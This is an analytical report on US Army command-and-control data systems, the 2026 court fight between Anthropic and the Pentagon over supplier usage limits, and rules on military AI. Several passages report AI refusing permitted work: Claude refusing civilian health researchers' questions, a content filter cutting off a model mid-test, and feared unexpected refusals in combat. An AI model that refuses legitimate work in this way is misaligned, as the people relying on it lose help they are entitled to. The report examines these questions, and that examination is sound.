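The common data layer is the shared store from which NGC2's applications draw their data. In June, the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) announced a single baseline, led by Anduril, for the two divisions that had been testing separate versions. Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry move data between the cloud and devices in the field, while Raft's software catalogs the available data and services and converts data between formats. Under the single baseline, Lattice will also be the backbone at the 25th Infantry Division, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, and Lockheed Martin will help install it there.

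In the river example, an engineer who finds the central road flooded would enter the change once. The data layer would convert the entry into the common format and share it with every application permitted to read it. The planning tool, the logistics tracker and the division's map would then all show the road as flooded. A mistaken entry would spread just as quickly, so the layer also has to show who made each change and let that person's headquarters reverse it.

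Commanders keep some choice under this arrangement because the lead company at each division still adapts applications, algorithms and hardware to their priorities. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that the Army will pay nine companies $93.6 million over a year for applications that run on the baseline. Controlling formats and access centrally while leaving the choice of tools local gives most of the benefit of a common picture. It also makes the Army heavily dependent on whoever builds the baseline. Anduril's September contract for that work could reach $1.8 billion.

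### The Army Data Operations Center

A shared data store is of little use to a division that cannot get data into it. In Breaking Defense's *Army Data Operations Center is open for requests* (2026), Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian describes an exercise in which data from the Army's intelligence platform reached the 4th Infantry Division late and disrupted its targeting. The staff could not find the cause and spent time investigating when they should have been fighting. Kaloostian directs the Army Data Operations Center, which the Army opened on April 3, 2026, as a 180-day pilot under Army Cyber Command.

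A division's data team can now file a ticket with the center and leave the fault to specialists, most of them civilians. The center also employs "data brokers", who find the authoritative source for a piece of information, set up a secure connection and send the data where a commander needs it, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Army Launches Data Operations Center, Giving Warfighters Decisive Edge*. The center serves divisions and larger formations, so a brigade presumably has to ask through its division. SamSearch's *U.S. Army Initiates Centralized Data Operations Center Pilot Project*, a digest of contracting news, reports 68 requests since April, which shows some demand but not how many problems the center solved.

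Kaloostian blamed most of the units' frustration on red tape and "antiquated bureaucracies". Critics of central control could cite that remark, because higher offices had set up the cloud systems and access requests that the divisions were struggling with. Those offices would therefore be fixing a problem that was mostly their own, but no brigade could have fixed it from below. Better access also won't help a unit that lacks the people to use it. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reports that many Army units are not built to do so.

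### A network without a full schedule or price

A higher headquarters can give every unit the same picture only if every unit has the equipment, so the gaps GAO found in August 2026 in the Army's plans for NGC2 weaken the case for control at that level. The Army had scheduled deliveries only through fiscal 2027. Officials told GAO that nobody had prepared a cost estimate for the whole effort, though individual programs within it will have their own.

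The figures GAO did obtain suggest that the Army's 2032 goal is tight. Officials described a yearly budget of several billion dollars that would cover two units, software licenses and the replacement of older equipment. If the 4th Division counts as finished, 14 of the 15 planned divisions and corps remain. At two a year, they would take seven years, and the Army has six. The 4th Division's hardware, software and licenses alone cost more than $1 billion, and officials expect armored divisions to cost more than airborne ones.

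GAO recommended only a preliminary cost estimate, which could be a range, and a schedule that the Army would revise as it learned more. The Defense Department accepted both recommendations. Army officials told GAO that they were waiting for the prototypes to inform a long-term cost estimate, which makes some sense because early estimates for new software are often wrong. Army leaders also argue that moving too slowly is the greater danger to national defense (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*), but neither recommendation would have required the Army to slow down.

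The plans were still unsettled two months later. Anduril said in October that I Corps, which commands forces in the Pacific, should have NGC2 by the end of 2027. A company executive said there was no "locked plan" for the divisions after that, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the commander responsible for fielding the system said the timing depended on available resources. So for several years some brigades will use the common data layer and others will not, and a headquarters that commands both will have to connect them by other means.

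### When allies share data

Allies also own some of the data. NATO members mark shared information with confidentiality labels that software can read, following two standardization agreements (STANAGs). STANAG 4774 defines the label's contents: the security policy that applies, the classification, and categories such as the countries that may receive the information. STANAG 4778 defines how to attach the label to the data. The label can be inside the file, in a wrapper around it, or in a separate record that points to it. A digital signature can bind the label to the data so that any later change to either is detectable.

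Where two countries' networks meet, a program called a guard checks each file's label against the release rules and lets the file through or stops it. The country that produced the information decides who may have it, and a recipient normally needs that country's consent before passing it on.

These rules suit whole documents better than AI answers, which combine material from several documents. Suppose American, British and Polish troops share the river crossing, and the planning tool retrieves three items.

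| Item | Classification | Countries that may see it |
|---|---|---|
| American engineers' survey | Restricted | United States, Britain, Poland |
| Polish drone video | Secret | United States, Poland |
| Rainfall figures | Unclassified | United States, Britain, Poland |
| The tool's answer | Secret | United States, Poland |

The safe rule is to give the answer the highest classification among its sources and to release it only to countries that may see all of them. A British officer who asks the same question should receive an answer built without the Polish video. The tool may then rank the crossing sites differently for the two officers. Neither would know why unless the tool displayed a notice that it had left something out, and even that notice could reveal that the video exists.

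The label should reflect everything the tool retrieved, including documents it did not cite, because nobody can reliably tell which passages shaped the model's wording. Over time, this rule pushes many answers toward the strictest label. A trained person can write a version for wider release, but that takes time. The Polish information also remains in the log, and perhaps in the retrieval index, so Poland's limits have to apply there and to any later training on those logs.

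Coalition data is one of the best arguments for control by higher headquarters. Poland would want a promise about how the whole US Army handles Polish video, which a brigade commander cannot give. Organizations above the brigade also do the practical work of connecting with partners. Kaloostian cites a partner nation's video feed as the kind of connection his center could arrange, and in the Pacific the regional command provides joint task forces with the network they share with partners. GAO cites an Army evaluation reporting that NGC2 integrated data from multinational partners in early 2026, but does not describe how the system labeled the answers.

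### The objection from mission command

Mission command is the US Army's principle that a commander should state the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates as much freedom as possible to carry it out. A shared data layer makes this harder. Rangel told Osborn that the division commander now gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data". A general who can watch a single company stop at a road junction will be tempted to ask why, and then to tell it where to go, even though the company commander may know about a minefield that has not yet appeared on the general's map.

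Access to queries would be even more intrusive. To assess a plan honestly, a brigade staff has to ask awkward questions, such as how it would retreat if the crossing failed. If the division commander can read those questions as officers type them, some officers will stop asking them, and the plan will be worse.

Defenders of higher control reply that generals could already interfere by radio, and that a shared map removes one of their reasons for doing so. A division that can see where its brigades are does not have to keep calling them for reports. A brigade that can see its neighbors can also act without waiting for instructions. This is a good argument for sharing the map, which both levels need in order to fight, but it does not justify letting a division commander read the brigade's queries.

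Security monitoring does not justify showing a brigade's questions to its division commander either, because analysts at Army Cyber Command can look for stolen accounts without doing so. An army's access rules could let the division see the map immediately but open the queries only after the operation or for a formal inquiry. The Army's announcement of the common data baseline mentions no such rule. Without one, a brigade staff would have to rely on the division commander's restraint.

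## The dispute over limits set by AI suppliers

Suppliers can shape what an AI tool does in a command post, but they are outside the chain of command, so no shared superior can settle their disputes with commanders as one could between a brigade and a division. In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over the limits a supplier may set. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. The case concerned the whole Department rather than command posts, but a brigade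 that uses a supplier's model faces the same questions.

### Contract terms, training and technical access

A supplier's contract usually includes a usage policy, which lists things the customer promises not to do. The policy does not itself block requests, so if a staff officer breaks it, the model may still answer. The supplier can then only complain, sue or end the contract.

A company can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. The officer can see a refusal, but training can also bias the answers the model does give, even if nobody at the company intended it. For example, a planning tool might favor the cautious crossing in every river problem, and the officer would have little reason to suspect it.

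Technical access means the supplier can still reach the model after delivery. A company that runs the model on its own servers can change the version overnight, filter answers, read queries or close an account. The content filter that cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in the mission-analysis test presumably relied on this kind of access.

A sealed network, with no connection to the supplier, removes only the last of these.

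| Means of influence | What happens on a sealed network | What the army can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | They still bind, but the supplier cannot see whether the army obeys them | Negotiate different terms or buy elsewhere |
| Training | Nothing changes, because the refusals and tilts are in the weights | Test the exact version; retrain it if the license allows; change models |
| Technical access | It ends, until somebody carries in an update | Inspect each update and keep the old version |

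Anthropic, for example, delivers Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, to the Department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the queries. A monitoring program gives each query a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The deployed model does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which cloud companies and the Department test before anyone may use it. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case.

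Anthropic therefore kept influence over Claude Gov through the contract and the model's training, but it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. However, a cloud company that runs the servers may have access that Anthropic lacks, so a brigade that reaches the model over a network link still depends on an outside firm.

### Why a supplier would set limits

Anthropic mainly argues that it knows where its model fails. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon in January 2026 that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also feared that, in surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Manufacturers routinely set limits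 of this kind. Aircraft makers, for example, publish maximum loads, and air forces don't regard these as attempts to command their pilots.

The company also argued that either side may choose not to do business with the other. At the appeal hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move off Claude.

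A supplier's knowledge of its model's failure modes justifies limits on weapons much better than limits on surveillance. Amodei also wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right, but that is a view about what the law should be, and knowing how a model fails gives a company no special standing on it. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its reasons were not purely technical. And because it cannot see how the Department uses Claude Gov, it knows less about the missions than about the model.

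The aircraft comparison also fails in emergencies. An air force can overload its own aircraft and accept the risk, but under Anthropic's terms the Department could not lawfully exceed the company's limits without its consent.

### Why the Pentagon objects

The Pentagon's case is based on who holds authority over the armed forces. Military officers answer for their actions to an elected president and to Congress, which passes the laws, while company executives do not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. A supplier that can decide which lawful operations may use a tool gains some of the power of command without any of the responsibility.

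The problem is more serious in combat. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department feared troops could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. A brigade that relies on a tool to match guns to targets could lose several minutes returning to manual methods while under enemy shelling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

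Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No army could plan around that, and a headquarters whose communications were jammed could not make the call. The California court read Anthropic's remark as an offer to allow exceptions. It found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

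If a commander knows in advance that a tool may not be used for a certain task, the staff can use another tool or do the task by hand, but they cannot prepare for an unexpected refusal or a decision the supplier makes during a battle. The Pentagon's argument is therefore very strong against requiring the supplier's approval in real time and against undisclosed training that makes a tool refuse tasks. It is weaker against two exclusions written into a contract.

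Evidence that Claude would fail troops in combat is thin. Steptoe names two pieces of evidence behind the ruling for the Pentagon, and neither was a refusal in combat. The first is that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was evidently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency that was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second, which is disputed, is that Anthropic had asserted that a military operation would breach its terms.

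### From a contract clause to a ban

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that was to run Claude. Anthropic already had an agreement worth up to $200 million and a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all usage limits, and Anthropic gave up most of them. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic permitted weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

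On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Relations between the Department and Anthropic were also worsening after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

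Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits, which would treat Claude as a necessity rather than a danger.

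Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, relying on two laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Days later the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

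Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the company had become hostile in the press. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" and that a deployed model does not change.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own process for judicial review. The laws define a supply-chain risk in similar words, but the outcomes of both cases depended on the differences.

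| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
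| Ruling in 2026 | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, punished the company without a prior hearing, and exceeded its powers under § 3252. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. According to Lin, the government's only remaining argument was that the Department could not trust the company.

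She found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She cited the Defense Production Act threat, Michael's friendly email, and talks between the government and Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model. She also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Department's own testing would miss hidden biases.

Lin's order leaves the Department free to choose any AI supplier, which limits the control suppliers gain from the ruling. The Department could have dropped Claude over the two exclusions as soon as Anthropic insisted on them, but it could not use § 3252 to punish the company and forbid defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

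### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

On April 8, the Washington court refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Department reaffirmed its decision in early June.

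In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that training Claude to refuse some tasks amounts to manipulating how the product works. RedState reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. According to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

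Anthropic's lack of access to its model after deployment did not decide the matter in the company's favor, because the majority also considered the next version. An army eventually has to replace its model, and Anthropic would train the replacement. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the Department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A sealed network protects the version already inside it, but with every update the military must ask again what the supplier has trained the model to do.

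The two cases appear to conflict over what Anthropic can enforce. In California, the company showed that it had no technical means to enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov. In Washington, the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both can be true, because the requests a model refuses need not be the ones the supplier's contract forbids. Claude might answer a query that breaks the surveillance exclusion and refuse a harmless one from a disease researcher.

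The majority also approved the way the Department acted, saying Hegseth did not have to review every contractor's every use of Claude before choosing a "clean break". The judges considered his failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to reply and did not change his mind. They also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. That finding differs from Lin's finding of retaliation and does not depend on the wording of either law. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of § 3252.

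Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in the law should cover only deliberate subversion or deception, because the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", describe hostile acts. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The dissent identifies a weakness in the ruling. Every AI company trains its models, so the majority's test would cover Anthropic's competitors too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it could also cover a software company able to cut off customers who do not pay. The majority's practical concern is still reasonable, because tests before deployment cannot cover every request a headquarters might make, and a refusal that testers missed would first appear in use. But that is a reason to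 distrust any model nobody has tested thoroughly, including one from a company that does not object to the Pentagon's terms.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

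Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take it. Meanwhile, the § 4713 exclusion stays in force and the California injunction still blocks the wider ban.

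### The terms other suppliers face

Hegseth's January instruction covers any contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI could not keep exclusions like Anthropic's unless the Department made an exception.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In an internal memo, later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so the memo is poor evidence of what the contract contains. If "safety layer" means software that screens queries and answers, OpenAI's limits would depend partly on technology, whereas Anthropic's two exclusions depended on a contract. On a sealed network, the software would work only as long as the Pentagon chose to run it.

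An "any lawful use" clause settles less than either side suggests. It removes the supplier's contractual objections but does not change the model, which can still refuse a lawful request because of how the company trained it. To prevent that, the Department would have to require disclosure of trained refusals, test for them, or obtain the right to retrain the model.

The clause also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The Department's own lawyers will usually decide first, and a court may not consider the matter for years. A supplier that accepts the clause is trusting those lawyers' judgment on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though other rules also cover both. Companies that sell rifles or trucks are normally in the same position. Anthropic would reply that a truck maker can describe what its product will do more exactly than an AI supplier can.

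### How long it took to remove Claude

The Department had used Claude Gov for about a year when it ordered the model's removal. It gave itself 180 days, which would have ended in early September. Mondaq gives September 30 as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities. News reports of the September 25 ruling still described the removal as under way, and there is no public confirmation that the Department finished on time. According to Steptoe, in mid-October the Department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order needed to apply the ban broadly to contractors.

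Six months is a long time to keep using software that the secretary had called an urgent threat to national security. Most likely, the Department could not replace Claude quickly without disrupting its work. Gradual changeovers are also normal good practice, and the 180 days covered both the Department's networks and its contractors, some of whom had built Claude into their own products. This period therefore shows that the Department as a whole depended on Claude, but not how long a single headquarters would need to change models.

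A brigade may buy a planning application from one company without knowing that another company's model generates the answers. Anthropic's exclusions reached the Department partly through contractors' platforms, so the ban had to cover those platforms too. An army needs a list of which model each application uses before it can replace any of those models.

### Decision sovereignty

"Decision sovereignty", a design from April 2026, is meant to reduce this dependence by placing replaceable models behind an interface that the state controls. In the river example, the interface would handle every step except the ranking, which the model would return in a fixed format. If one supplier withdrew, an administrator could send the next query to another approved model, and the officer would see the same screen. The state would control five of the six things identified in the river example and obtain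 only the model from outside.

The design deals well with technical access, provided that the models run on the state's own hardware. It also gives the state more bargaining power over contract terms, since a buyer with two working substitutes can refuse conditions it dislikes. It does much less about training, because changing models replaces one company's refusals and biases with another's. If every leading supplier trains its models to refuse the same request, switching doesn't help. An interface could automatically send a refused query to a second model. It could also send every query to two models and show the staff where the answers differ, which would expose some biases but take longer on a field server.

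Models are also less interchangeable than the design requires. In the WARBENCH test, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war noticeably more often than Qwen3.5-397B. A headquarters that switched from Claude to Qwen would see no change on its screens, but the advice could be worse. Instructions written for one model may work poorly with another.

A substitute is useful only if the army has approved it before the emergency. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a new supplier could not take over immediately. Each headquarters would need a second model that is already tested, licensed and loaded, and the army would have to pay for it even if nobody used it.

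The state can also come to depend on whoever builds the interface, much as the US Army already depends on Anduril for its common data baseline. If a single company wrote the interface and controlled its code, the state could easily replace a model but would find it very hard to replace that company. The state would have useful control of the interface only if it owned the formats and could hire someone else to maintain it.

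An army could test all this in an exercise. The organizers would switch off the main model at night without warning and measure how long the staff took to get a usable plan from the substitute. They would also give both models the same questions and count how many recommendations differed. The Pentagon's removal of Claude has produced no such public figures.

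## The case for rules set outside the chain of command

Supporters of outside rules want legislatures, treaties and independent reviewers to limit how armies use AI in their decisions, rather than leave a headquarters to judge the risk alone. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits mainly because a company does not answer to voters. That objection does not apply to a legislature or a ratified treaty.

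The river crossing mostly endangers the brigade's own soldiers, but a target nomination can endanger other people. Suppose a tool scans drone video of the area near the river, marks a farmhouse as an enemy command post and nominates it for a strike. If the tool is wrong, a family may die, and the brigade staff may never learn of the mistake.

### Who gains from speed and who bears the error

A commander gains directly from faster targeting, because an enemy command post destroyed before dawn cannot direct fire at the crossing. If the targeting is wrong, the family in the farmhouse is harmed. Commanders may care a great deal about that family, and they can be court-martialed for an unlawful attack. But they are under constant time pressure and may never hear about a wrong nomination. For much the same reason, most countries do not let a drug company approve its own drugs.

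In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said the national security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). His comparison leaves out the risks to foreign civilians, though he may be right about the risks to the United States.

Civilians in a country that U.S. forces attack cannot vote for members of Congress. A legislature is independent of the military headquarters, but it answers to voters on the attacking side. This is one argument for treaties, which give a say to governments whose people might be attacked. Treaties can also ease competition, since an army gives up less by accepting a limit that its rivals also accept.

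Supporters also want outsiders to investigate mistakes. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children. The story does not attribute the strike to AI, but the armed forces that carried it out are also investigating it.

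### Why existing law might be enough

Defenders of the present system reply that the law of war binds a commander whatever tool the staff used. Attackers must direct their fire only at military targets, do everything feasible to verify them, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Army lawyers also advise commanders, and can object to the strike on the farmhouse whether a sergeant or a program suggested it.

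President Trump's June 2026 order on military and intelligence AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the order places accountability in the chain of command rather than with external regulators.

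States also take a long time to agree on new international rules. They took up the issue of lethal autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention in 2013 and still disagree about how to define them, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. A treaty would restrain only the states that obeyed it, and some states leave treaties when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states withdrew from the ban on anti-personnel mines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

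The argument about adversaries is strong against banning a useful weapon but much weaker against requiring an army to test a targeting tool, because an army gains nothing from striking the wrong target, whatever its enemy does.

The argument from existing law has a gap because the law of war does not specify how to measure a tool's error rate or what rate is acceptable. Somebody has to measure it before the tool reaches the field, since a military lawyer usually reviews one proposed strike at a time and may not know how often the tool has mistaken farmhouses for command posts. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the existing framework contested and incomplete, and one of the remedies they examine is oversight across a system's whole life.

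Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions comes closest to requiring such tests. It obliges member states to review whether any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be lawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. The case is stronger for a tool that nominates targets than for one that ranks river crossings. The law of war has little bearing on the ranking unless the plan includes shelling the far bank or moving the brigade through a village.

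### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the whole Department, including the Army, but Congress did not pass it and the Department can rewrite it.

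The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both need realistic testing against an enemy who tries to defeat them, and controls that a trained operator can understand and use to switch the weapon off.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a base from incoming attacks.

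No one, including the Pentagon, has settled what "appropriate" means. In 2016 the United States told the UN that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment depends on the circumstances. That is sensible, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond and a staff studying a farmhouse may have an hour. But an officer who spends ten seconds on each nomination and one who spends ten minutes could both claim to meet the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the latest version of the directive for failing to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 original.

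Australia's coalition partners use three different formulations for the human role, according to The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army. Britain, for example, uses "context-appropriate human involvement", while many campaigners and some governments prefer "meaningful human control". None of these phrases sets a minimum time, a minimum amount of evidence or a maximum error rate, so replacing one with another would change little in a command post.

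The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it clearly excludes the tool that ranks the crossings. The farmhouse is a harder case, but if an officer accepts the nomination and a gun crew fires ordinary shells, the directive covers neither the tool, which is not a weapon, nor the shells, which are excluded as unguided munitions. An AI output would then have led to a strike without the main US policy on autonomy applying at any point.

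If the tool passes the target directly to a guided munition, a reviewer could treat the tool as part of the weapon system. The directive requires such a system's data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action falls under the directive.

Even on this broad reading, an officer's approval could make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. Developers therefore have a reason to include an approval step even if the officer does little more than press a button.

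A broader set of rules covers both tools. In 2020 the Department adopted five ethical principles that call for all its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under them, the crossing tool needs a defined use, testing for that use and methods that staff can audit. The principles do not specify how accurate the tool must be or who may stop the Army from fielding it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

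NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or restricted human judgment. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld a new version from the public. Congress should know which, because the fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive.

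NSPM-11 also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, due by the same date. That policy could matter more for command posts, since the order does not limit it to weapons. At the same time, Trump rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and its associated guidance. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memo "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. A safeguard that the next president can revoke by memo gives people outside the country little lasting protection, even if, as defenders of executive control can argue, voters chose a new president and got a new policy.

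The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine on targeting, which is closer to the farmhouse case. NDTV reports that it approved the new text in April without announcing it. The text describes current systems, in which a human initiates actions, and possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true, since the doctrine describes AI-initiated action only as a future possibility.

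The new doctrine has more on reducing civilian harm. It warns that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The text is unclassified, yet the latest version available to the public dates from 2018. Armies have good reason to keep their targets secret, but that reason applies much less to the general principles they use to choose them.

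### International texts

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues that legal duties belong to people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. It wants armies to use decision-support tools to aid human judgment without replacing it, to train users in the tools' limits, and to leave enough time for a real decision. It goes further on autonomous weapons, seeking a treaty to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people.

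The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise to test their systems, train staff to avoid automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence), and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. The declaration provides no inspectors or penalties to enforce these promises.

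A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague in 2023. After the first summit, the Dutch government set up an independent Global Commission, whose 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, urges states and companies to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, endorsed a text on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United States and China did not endorse it, although the United States had backed the previous summit's text in 2024.

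In Resolution 79/239, from December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and invited states to give their views. It has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, but none of these resolutions bind member states. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but such a treaty might not cover software that only recommends a target.

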